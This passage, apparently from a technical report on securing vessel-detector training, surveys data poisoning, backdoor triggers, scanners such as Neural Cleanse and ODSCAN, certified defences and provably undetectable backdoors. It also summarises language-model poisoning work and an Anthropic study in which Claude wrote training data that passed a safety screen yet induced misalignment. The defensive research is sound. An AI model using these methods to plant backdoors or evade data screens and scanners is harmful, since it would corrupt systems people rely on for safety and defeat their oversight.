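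Lee and Lee report that the poisoned detector mistook the boat for a ferry in all 168 frames of one video clip and in none of the 528 frames of another. Its average precision was still 85.8% over all classes and 93.7% for boats, so an ordinary test would not have raised suspicion. Frames of the same clip are so alike that the results amount to two observations, and Lee and Lee describe the conditions as limited. The consequences in their scenario are also milder than they suggest, because a ship that mistakes a boat for a ferry still detects an obstacle and can avoid it. They did not test the more dangerous case, in which the network treats the boat as open water. Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, concentrated the changes on the image regions that matter most to the network. They report a considerable loss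 of accuracy for small and mid-sized vessels.

#### How much poison an attack needs

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO measured how much poisoned data is needed to compromise a detector of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They had 1,456 images. They pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck", so that the detector would also report military trucks in images with the patch at test time.

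With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on at most 10% of the test images. With 40%, it succeeded on up to 52.2%, but the detector's F1 score on clean images, which accounts for both missed and false detections, fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, a drop any developer would notice. In many cases, the detector misclassified clean images as trucks about as frequently as patched ones, so the wrong labels probably caused much of the misclassification without the patch.

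In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can poison a language model without controlling a large share of its training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents did not work reliably.

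The figure of 250 should not be assumed to apply to ships, since a fifth of TNO's images, at most 291, achieved little. But the finding behind the 250 figure does undermine percentage limits. Under a limit of 5% per outside source, one source could still supply 2,500 images to a set of 50,000, and more as the set grows. It is safer to also cap the number of images that enter the set without individual inspection.

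### From the recording to the finished training set

The order of the protective steps matters. If developers clean the data before recording where they came from, they can no longer tell which supplier sent the bad pictures. Splitting the data before looking for duplicates may leave copies of the same picture in both the training and test sets.

#### Recording where the data came from

Bureau Veritas asks for twelve items of metadata for each dataset, including its provenance, the reason for choosing it, its size, earlier processing, likely biases, storage location and retention period. Its note gives the example of an annotated set of 50,000 images for detecting vessels and obstacles. Under biases, the note records that most of the images were taken in daytime, which might affect accuracy at night. It also records a shortage of smaller vessels in a second dataset, of AIS tracks.

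In the example, the 50,000 images were chosen because they suit "ship detection in high-resolution optical remote sensing images", meaning pictures taken from aircraft or satellites. The note does not comment on the mismatch with a camera 12.5 metres above the water, where hulls appear from the side, often against the horizon. If a supplier filled in the form this way for a shipboard detector, a careful reader could reject the dataset before anyone trained on it. The development data in the example also expire after five years, whereas a ship may sail for 25. An investigator of a collision in the tenth year would want the pictures the network was trained on.

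For its own recordings, a shipyard should supplement the form for each dataset with a record of every voyage, listing the ship, the camera and lens, the route, the weather, and everyone who handled the files. *Guidance Notes on Data Integrity for Marine and Offshore Operations* (2016), from the American classification society ABS, uses the legal term "chain of custody" for such a chronological record. ABS defines data integrity as accuracy, consistency and completeness. This is much broader than the absence of unauthorised changes, so when a supplier promises "data integrity", the shipyard should ask which of these properties the supplier has checked.

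Bureau Veritas also lists ten dimensions of data quality, with an example for each. The examples cover live data on board as well as training data. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a vessel detector.

| Dimension | Bureau Veritas's example | Possible rule for a detector's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Impute missing values | Look up a missing camera height in the installation records, but never guess a missing box |
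| Accuracy and validity | Cross-check labels against verified sources | Compare labelled ships with AIS tracks, bearing in mind that many small boats have none |
| Uniqueness | Remove duplicate entries | Thin out nearly identical video frames |
| Consistency | Standardise formats | Use one clock for all sensors and one rule on whether a box includes the mast |
| Timeliness | Set latency limits for live input | Record the route again after a wind farm or new pier appears |
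| Availability | Provide fall-backs for missing live input | Keep a second copy of the original recordings |
| Relevance | Filter by operational domain | Exclude pictures taken from the air |
| Detail and resolution | Filter out coarse data | Keep boats that are only 16 pixels wide if the network has to find them at that size |
| Volume | Augment underrepresented classes | Record more kayaks, since mirrored copies show the same ones again |
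| Real-world representation | Combine diverse scenarios | Fill every combination of light, waves and boat type |

The note leaves the thresholds to the provider and deployer. IACS's *Data quality and management for the safety of MASS* (2024), a paper the classification societies submitted to IMO while it was drafting the MASS Code, recommends that developers set and record the acceptance criterion for each dimension during design, and consider whether current technology can measure it. A developer who chooses the permitted label error rate after seeing the audit will be tempted to pick one the data already meet.

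IACS also applies different quality dimensions at different stages of the data's life. Consistency and compliance matter when engineers identify the data they need, while completeness, continuity and timeliness matter when sensors collect them. Metadata should state what the function requires, which formats and sources the technology requires, and which security and data standards apply. The paper covers data that ships generate and use in operation, and it never mentions training data or labels. Its scheme transfers easily to training data but includes no criterion for identifying an incorrect bounding box.

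#### Access, hashes and signatures

The next step is to decide who may change which data. Annotators need to edit labels but not pictures. The engineers who train the network should have read-only access to the training set, and a separate team should hold the test set. Otherwise, an attacker with one password can add poisoned pictures to the training set and delete the test pictures of boats that would expose them. A log that nobody can edit should record every change.

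A cryptographic hash makes later changes to the training data detectable. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single pixel value changes about half of the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer lists the hashes of all pictures and label files in a manifest, and before each training run a program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

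Someone who can alter both the pictures and the manifest can replace the old hashes with ones that match the altered pictures. The developer therefore signs the manifest with a secret key kept off the training server. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid one. Each cleaning step creates a new version of the data, so each version needs its own signed manifest that refers to the previous one.

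A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents were correct to begin with. If a camera's clock was an hour slow or a supplier delivered doctored pictures, the hash will still match. Hashing in the camera at the moment of capture leaves less time for tampering, but the scene itself may still be misleading, for instance if an attacker has put up a painted dummy.

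#### Checking the labels

A second annotator can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If the annotator checks 300 boats and finds no error, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the annotator finds two errors, the same conclusion requires a sample of about 630 boats. The sampled boats should all be different, since annotation tools often copy a box, along with any mistakes in it, from one frame to the next.

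The second annotator should search the pictures without seeing the first one's boxes, or the boats that the first one missed will stay unmarked. Suppose the first annotator marks 950 boats and the second 940, and 900 of these are the same. Together they have found 990. If their oversights were independent, the estimated total would be 950 × 940 / 900 ≈ 992 boats, so both would have missed about two. In reality, both will tend to miss the same hazy boats near the horizon, so the true number will be higher. Radar tracks from the same voyage can reveal some of the boats they missed. Bureau Veritas recommends annotators with expertise in the field. A former deck officer will probably recognise a distant fishing boat that a general labelling contractor takes for a wave.

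Such an audit offers little protection against an attacker who changes only a few labels. If 50 of 50,000 labels are false, a sample of 300 misses all of them 74% of the time. The audit offers no protection against Lee and Lee's ferries, because their labels are correct.

#### Duplicates and outliers

Identical files have identical hashes, so exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, developers often shrink each picture to a tiny greyscale image and compare the patterns of light and dark. This works badly at sea because small boats disappear. If a 1920 by 1080 picture is reduced to 9 by 8 cells, each cell covers about 213 by 135 pixels, and a boat 16 pixels wide is lost. The program would discard pictures of different boats because the sky and water match. Selecting pictures by time and voyage works better. The developer can keep one frame every few seconds, and more when a new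 boat comes into view.

Outlier detection means searching for pictures that differ from the rest. Liezenga and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, on ordinary photographs. It reconstructs familiar textures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error peaks where a patch has been pasted in. Their program averages the error over small squares and flags a picture if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

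In a test on vehicle images, a randomly chosen patched picture had a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one 94.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% for an existing method of finding patches. But half of the test pictures had patches, and a real attacker would poison far fewer. If 50 of 50,000 pictures were poisoned, and the program flagged 90% of those and 10% of the clean ones, it would flag about 5,040 pictures, of which 45 would be poisoned. A person could look through these in a few days and would probably recognise the patches, which are easy to see.

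Lee and Lee's ferry pictures have no patch, but they might still be detectable because the network's internal values place them among boats while they are labelled "ferry". A developer can search for pictures whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. This requires a reference set that the attacker has not tampered with. *SAGE* (2026) attempts to clean poisoned data by their similarity to such verified examples. The shipyard could use a few thousand pictures that it recorded and labelled itself as the reference set.

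Attackers can also adapt to these filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, placed poisoned samples close together so that each made the others look normal. With 3% of the data poisoned, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% despite several kinds of outlier removal. Outlier removal can also discard valid data, such as a picture of a wooden boat in low sun. A program that deletes outliers automatically will remove the rare scenes that are most important for training the detector, so a person should review flagged pictures.

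#### Splitting by voyage

The developer finally assigns whole voyages to the training set or the test set. The developer should create artificial variants, such as mirrored or darkened pictures, after this split, or a mirrored copy of a test picture could end up in the training set. The test voyages should differ from the training voyages as much as future voyages will. If the ship will always sail between the same two ports, the developer can legitimately train the network on pictures of that coast, but should check whether the same local ferry appears in both sets. If the ship will sail elsewhere, the test set needs pictures of a coast that does not appear in the training set.

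### A guarantee by majority vote

Unlike these steps, a certified defence can bound the damage from poisoned pictures that get through. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed one such defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, in the paper of the same name. It is also the defence against poisoning that Yoo and Jo cite.

The developer splits the training data into k parts without overlap and trains a separate network on each. All k networks vote on the class of a new picture, and the class with the most votes wins. Because each training picture belongs to only one part, adding or removing one can change at most one network's vote.

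Let the winning class have n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. In the worst case, each change to the training set turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. After r changes, the winner still has at least n₁ − r votes and the runner-up at most n₂ + r. The winner stays ahead as long as

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means r < (n₁ − n₂)/2

If ties go to the original winner, r may also equal (n₁ − n₂)/2. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes, so whether r may equal this value depends on the two classes involved.

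If 160 of 250 networks vote "boat", 70 vote "buoy" and 20 vote for other classes, "boat" leads "buoy" by 90 votes. After 45 changes, the vote could be 115 to 115, so "boat" withstands 45 changes if it wins ties and 44 if "buoy" does. This holds for any pictures the attacker might add. It also holds for backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, provided that the trigger alone would not fool networks trained on clean data.

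Altering a picture counts as two changes, removing the original and adding a new version, so the 45 changes cover only 22 altered pictures. If the new version belongs to a different part of the data than the original, the alteration affects two networks. Forty-five images are 0.09% of a training set of 50,000, or 1.8 seconds of video at 25 frames per second.

The proof depends on two conditions. First, the part to which a picture is assigned must depend only on the picture itself. If the developer assigned files to the parts in turn, one extra file at the start would shift all the others and could change every network. Levine and Feizi instead choose the part by adding up the picture's pixel values and taking the remainder after division by k. Second, training on the same pictures must always produce the same network, so they sort the pictures before training and fix the starting point of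 the random number generator.

#### What the guarantee costs

With 250 networks and 50,000 pictures, each network is trained on about 200 pictures and so learns little. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of changes for which half of the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified.

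| Training set | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None, since under half were correct |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

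A single network trained on all of CIFAR-10 typically exceeds 90%. The vote of 160 to 70 is also optimistic for 250 networks, because at 35.17% accuracy only about 88 of them classify an average picture correctly. Adding networks raises the largest possible guarantee, k/2, but beyond a point the individual networks become so weak that the typical guarantee shrinks. On a ship, protection against nine poisoned training pictures would not justify an ensemble that misclassifies three pictures in ten in normal operation. The ensemble would also have to run every network on every picture, which means 650 million weights for 250 copies of NavEYE's small detector.

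The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is much better if the attacker can change only the labels. All the networks can then learn general visual features from the full set of pictures without labels, and only the labels have to be divided among them. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 250 such networks reached 90.33% accuracy and withstood 124 flipped labels for the median test picture. This method would suit a shipyard that records its own voyages and sends the pictures to a contractor for labelling, but not one that buys pictures, because a poisoned picture would reach every network through the shared training on unlabelled pictures.

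A shipyard could also assign data to networks by supplier instead of by picture, so that each supplier can influence only one network, however many pictures it delivers. With 25 networks and a vote of 19 to 4, seven suppliers could falsify everything they send without changing the result. The same proof applies, but only if the records of origin are sound, because an attacker who can register under twenty names controls twenty suppliers. The shipyard also needs many suppliers or voyages for each network, which few projects will have.

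#### Later certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several networks. A poisoned picture then reaches more than one network, but the overlap follows a fixed pattern, which the method uses to certify robustness against larger attacks. Bagging, a related method, draws random subsets, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

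Defences of this kind may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to get a prediction right, a training set of N samples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If so, Deep Partition Aggregation is already optimal up to a constant factor when it uses the most data-efficient learner. A detector that needs 1,000 pictures to recognise a fishing boat could tolerate only on the order of 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of 50,000. Better protection would require more data or networks that learn from fewer examples.

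Other researchers analyse the training of a single network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a range for each weight that covers every value the permitted tampering could produce, then checks whether the prediction stays the same across these ranges. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the method can fail to certify a safe prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this by expressing training and attack as one optimisation problem and solving it exactly. The computation needed for such problems tends to grow very quickly with their size, so certifying a detector with 2.6 million weights this way is a distant goal.

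#### Why detectors are harder

These voting guarantees all apply to classifiers, which give one answer per picture. A detector returns a variable number of boxes, and two networks rarely draw exactly the same box. Before the networks can vote, a program has to decide which boxes refer to the same boat, and a single poisoned network might influence that matching in ways the vote count doesn't capture. Nobody appears to have published a certificate against poisoning for a complete object detector. Some certified defences for detectors exist, but they cover patches that appear in the picture during operation.

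A developer could instead certify the answer to a simpler question, such as whether there is any boat in a given sector of the view. Each network would output yes or no, and an alarm could require fewer than a majority of yes votes. Suppose the threshold is 50 of 250 networks. If 160 detect a boat, an attacker would need 111 changes to suppress the alarm, well over twice as many as under majority voting. If ten networks detect a boat in an empty sector, 40 changes would create a false alarm. It makes sense for a ship to have more protection against missed boats than against false alarms, although frequent false alarms would cause problems too. This method could only back up the ordinary detector, because it doesn't give a boat's bounding box or distance.

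### Poison written to pass the screen

An experiment with language models shows how a patient attacker might deal with filters. The experiment concerned emergent misalignment, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) defines as broad misbehaviour caused by training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

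In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked whether training data that passes a safety screen could still cause such misbehaviour. They instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write such data for a small research model and let Claude practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude produced texts, mostly fiction and role-play, that passed the screen and still made the small model misaligned.

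Much of this does not apply to a vessel detector, which does not converse, has no general standards of conduct to lose, and cannot learn them from stories. There is no evidence that a few mislabelled buoys in its training data would make it behave badly in general.

The effect of repeated attempts does carry over. Suppose a filter for incoming pictures stops 99% of poisoned batches, and the supplier learns whether each batch passed. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 300 variants has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each rejection will need fewer. Poison Frogs already works this way, adjusting a picture step by step until a network misreads it but a person doesn't. An attacker with a copy of the developer's filter could include it in a similar search.

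The developer should test a filter against someone who is allowed to practise on it, because a filter that stops old attacks may not stop new ones. The developer should tell suppliers only that a delivery was rejected, without giving a score or a reason for each picture, and should review suppliers whose deliveries are repeatedly rejected. A batch that passes the filter can first be used to train a trial network. If that network misses boats that the previous version found on the shipyard's own test voyages, the developer can leave the batch out and use the record of origin to find everything else from the same source.

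## Checking a trained model for hidden backdoors

A shipyard can screen only the training data it has access to, and many detectors were first trained on other data. Typically, a company or research group trains a network on a large collection of general photographs and publishes the weights. A supplier then fine-tunes the network, which means training it further, on ship images and sells the result to the shipyard. The supplier may never have seen the original photographs either.

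*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020 to study hidden backdoors. It calls the supply chain of outside datasets and models a major vulnerability, because no single organisation can fully vet the ones it relies on. A backdoor can enter through poisoned data, a dishonest trainer who controls the whole training process, or direct changes to the network's weights or design.

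### Why fine-tuning and ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The simplest backdoor is a single unit that reacts only to the trigger. Suppose its weighted sum is well below zero for every ordinary picture and positive when the trigger is in view. The network sets negative sums to zero, so on ordinary pictures the unit doesn't affect the boxes or the test score.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove this unit, however many clean ship pictures the supplier uses. If one of its weights changed slightly, its output on those pictures would still be zero, so the loss doesn't depend on that weight and training doesn't change it. Real backdoors involve many units, some of which also react to ordinary pictures, so fine-tuning can weaken them. But BadNets, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, found that they could survive retraining for a new task.

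An ordinary test can miss a backdoor because it measures average performance and the trigger is rare. If 5 of 10,000 test pictures contain the trigger and the network fails on all five, the score falls by 0.05 percentage points. The attack that TNO tested on its vehicle detector lowered performance on clean images by more than 20 points, but a competent attacker would avoid such an obvious drop.

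### Triggers in front of a real camera

The attacker can show the ship's computer a trigger without having access to it. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Al-Sarawi, Surya and Abbott (2022) used an ordinary T-shirt from a market as the trigger. They planted backdoors in four common detectors, which then failed to draw a box around a person wearing the shirt. In tests on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames in total, they report that the effect withstood movement, creases in the fabric, and changes in distance, angle and lighting.

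In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) achieved a similar effect for objects of any class by poisoning only the training data. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a relation between several objects instead of a pattern on one of them. Attacks that hid or misclassified a single object succeeded more than 98% of the time with one trigger and more than 95% of the time with several.

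At sea, such a backdoor could make the detector miss one particular boat while still finding all the others. No published study seems to have tested a physical trigger on a ship's detector. Distance would make the attack harder, because on a boat 16 pixels wide in the image, a trigger a tenth as wide as the boat is less than two pixels wide. But a larger trigger might still work, as might a small one when the boat is close and the ship has little time left to turn.

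### Reconstructing a possible trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the trained network. It needs the network's weights and a set of clean pictures, but not the original training data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that if a trigger makes the network assign pictures of every other class to the attacker's target class, it creates a shortcut to that class, so a smaller change than usual is enough to make the network assign a picture to it.

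For each class t, the program looks for a pattern p and a mask m that specifies where, and how opaquely, to paste the pattern. A picture x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The program adjusts m and p step by step to minimise L(x′, t) + λ·|m| over all the clean pictures. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to class t. The second, λ times the sum of the mask's values, is small when the patch is small and faint.

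The program then compares the patch sizes across classes. It calculates an anomaly index for each patch by dividing the distance between its size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. A patch counts as a backdoor if it is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, suppose the patches for seven classes cover 20, 88, 94, 100, 106, 112 and 118 pixels. The median size is 100 and the median distance is 12, so the 20-pixel patch has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 12) ≈ 4.5. The other patches all have an index of about 1 or less.

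This comparison does not work for a network with only two classes, such as "boat" and "buoy". The two patch sizes are equally far from their median, so both indices are always 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67, even if one patch is a hundred times smaller than the other. An inspector would have to compare the patches with those from a network known to be clean.

Attackers can also design triggers that the search misses. The search works less well for large triggers, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020). *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a faint trigger with adjusted opacity. With this trigger, the target class's index ranged from 0.09 to 1.76 across six datasets, always below the threshold. The search can fail even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), it sometimes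 missed the simple patches it was designed to find. It also found highly effective "triggers" for classes without a backdoor. One of these looked like an aeroplane, so pasting it into a picture naturally made the network answer "aeroplane".

The search is much larger for object detectors, because the scanner must also work out which objects the attacker wants to alter and where the trigger sits relative to them. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one detector, far over the programme's ten-minute limit. ODSCAN, a scanner from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, took a few hundred seconds. It first selects the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, such as boats mislabelled as buoys. It then optimises a patch near those objects, focusing on the boxes that respond most, and restricts the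 patch to a polygon because a physical trigger is usually a compact object.

On 594 detectors, about half of them with backdoors, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that ODSCAN fails when the attack doesn't turn one specific class into another. This appears to include Luo and colleagues' attack, which hides objects of any class and is more dangerous for a ship than an attack that changes an object's class.

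### Looking for traces in the activations

Pictures with a trigger often produce unusual activations, the values inside the network, even when the pictures look normal to a person. Two methods from 2018 use these activations to find the poisoned training pictures. Both need the weights and the training data, so a supplier can use them but a shipyard that receives only the weights can't.

Tran, Li and Madry's method looks for what they call spectral signatures. For every picture labelled "buoy", the program records the list of activations rᵢ from a layer near the network's output. It subtracts the average list r̄, finds the direction v in which the lists vary most, and scores each picture as (v·(rᵢ − r̄))². The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains the network.

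This works if the poisoned pictures are numerous or unusual enough. If a share ε of the "buoy" pictures is poisoned, and their average activations lie a distance d from the clean average, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. The poisoned pictures are sure to dominate the variance if this amount exceeds σ², the largest variance among clean pictures in any direction. Meeting that condition requires a d of at least 4.6σ if 5% of the pictures are poisoned, and nearly 32σ if 0.1% are, so an attacker who needs only a few pictures has a good chance of escaping detection.

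Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, compresses the same lists to a few numbers and divides each class into two groups of similar pictures. A small, distinct group among the buoys might contain boats that an attacker has relabelled, or real buoys in fog, so a person has to look at it. An attacker can evade this check by choosing poisoned pictures whose activations resemble those of clean pictures.

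In a detector, the program would have to compare boxes instead of whole pictures. An attacker who wants the detector to miss boats may delete their boxes from the training labels. That leaves nothing to compare under "boat" or "buoy", so the developer would have to run the same analysis on the background.

TrojAI's evaluators found that backdoors can leave strong traces in a model's activations. They applied a simple linear rule to the activations of 40 language models with backdoors. At the best layer, a random input that set off the backdoor scored higher than a random input that didn't about 93.5% of the time on average. But they derived the rule from inputs that contained the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have.

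### Classifying whole models

Another approach classifies a whole trained network as clean or suspect. The inspector trains hundreds of networks, plants backdoors in about half of them, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights. The order of the units within a layer complicates this, because swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The TrojAI teams therefore sorted the weights first or built classifiers that ignore the order of the units.

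Once trained, the classifier is fast and needs only the inspected network's weights, not any pictures. It works best on small networks and when the inspector has suitable reference models. A shipyard could produce such models for a detector with 2.6 million weights, but they would represent only the kinds of backdoor that the shipyard had thought of, and an attacker can evade the check by using another kind.

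TrojAI tested this approach and trigger reconstruction in a series of competitions. Teams submitted scanning programs, and the American standards institute NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful method overall, and it reached an AUC of 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023 in the two object detection rounds.

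A scanner with an AUC of 0.93 can lower a buyer's risk, but it can't prove that a model is clean. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, the scanner can catch 85% of backdoors while wrongly flagging 15% of clean models. Nobody knows what share of models on the market have a backdoor, but if it were 100 out of 10,000, the scanner would flag 85 of these and 1,485 clean ones. Only about one flagged model in 18 would have a backdoor. Of the 8,430 models that passed, 15 would have one, so passing the scan would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.18%.

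Scanners can do worse on unfamiliar models. One team's scanner did well on the image classifiers from its own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. In a small test on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably, some scanners that had previously achieved a perfect AUC performed roughly as well as guessing. Clean networks also cause false alarms because they learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them too.

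### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find, so better scanners will not solve the problem in every case. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With a secret key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the network gives a different answer. The proof has two versions, which cover different situations.

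In the first case, the inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers. The trainer adds a component to the network that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. This works for any classifier and requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, an inspector who can read the weights might recognise the component, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

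In the second version, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot tell. It covers much simpler networks, which have one hidden layer with random weights and learn only the weights of the output layer. In one of these, the answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the lists gᵢ at random, while a dishonest one draws them so that, for a secret list k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the sign of the sum. Telling these lists from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems whose difficulty modern encryption also relies on. A similar construction for a layer of max(0, ·) units relies instead on the difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA. The dishonest trainer manipulates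 only the random numbers and otherwise follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data.

The second proof does not cover a deep detector whose layers all learn from ship images. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature version of the backdoor can survive further training, but leave open whether the second version can. Both versions require the attacker to control the exact numbers that enter the network. Someone who paints a boat cannot set exact pixel values through spray and haze, although error-correcting codes could make the signature version tolerate some noise. The result therefore doesn't show that a T-shirt trigger is undetectable, but it does mean that no scan can certify every model from an untrusted trainer as clean.

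An attacker who can only poison data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Kaneko proved that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels, a defender can recover it by running the attacker's training procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The proof does not cover pictures that the attacker has optimised to fit a secret rule, nor does it show how to detect that a backdoor exists. The method also needs examples of the trigger, which a shipyard will rarely have before an incident.

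### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One response to the impossibility proof is to neutralise backdoors without first detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the network's answers. This neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate, and on a ship it would first obscure small, distant boats. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and a T-shirt used as a trigger changes the picture far more than tolerable noise would.

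Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that stronger protection is possible when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. If they are nearly a linear function of the input, a program can estimate the answer for a suspicious input x* without using the network's own answer for x*. The program picks two random inputs on a straight line with x*, runs the network on them, and extrapolates to x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Each chosen input looks like an ordinary random one, so the backdoor rarely affects the network's answer for it.

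Extrapolation magnifies errors, so the network must be far more accurate than the result. To guarantee an error of at most δ at x*, the basic method needs a network accurate to δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. A colour picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, so the network's error would have to be about 124 million times smaller than δ. Even then, the basic method would not work for detecting boats, because whether a picture contains a boat is nowhere near a linear function of its pixels. Besides linear functions, the method works for polynomials and some simple classifiers, such as shallow decision trees, but it cannot yet be used for a vessel detector.

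Practical methods change the network or its activations, with no proof that they work. They include fine-tuning on clean pictures, pruning (removing units that clean pictures hardly use), and training a new network to imitate the old one. In a TrojAI test on street sign classifiers, simple pruning left the attack working 24% of the time. It also reduced accuracy to 71% for models with backdoors and 51% for clean ones. The loss on clean models matters because a buyer who treats every model without testing it first will mostly treat clean ones.

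The best method in that comparison corrected the activations while the network was running. Attacks then succeeded 7% of the time, and accuracy was 96% and 98% respectively. But its developers had trained it on 288 similar networks, half of them with backdoors, and it needed 300 reference pictures. Reese and colleagues conclude that the complete removal of backdoors remains unsolved.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

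Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can turn weak poison into a working backdoor. They fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written under instructions to answer in German. The prompts for these lists all contained the name Michael. The resulting model never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

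Another experiment used a small image classifier for handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the model classified only 9.8% of test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this share to 60.5%, while the model classified at most 0.3% of pictures without the patch as "7". Adding 9,000 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the share to 6.2%, so the quantity of data alone does not explain the effect.

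Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the task, so training cannot tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour, and it mostly picks the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule that out. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

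Here q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while a and c describe how difficult it is for training to link the backdoor behavior to the task or the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76.

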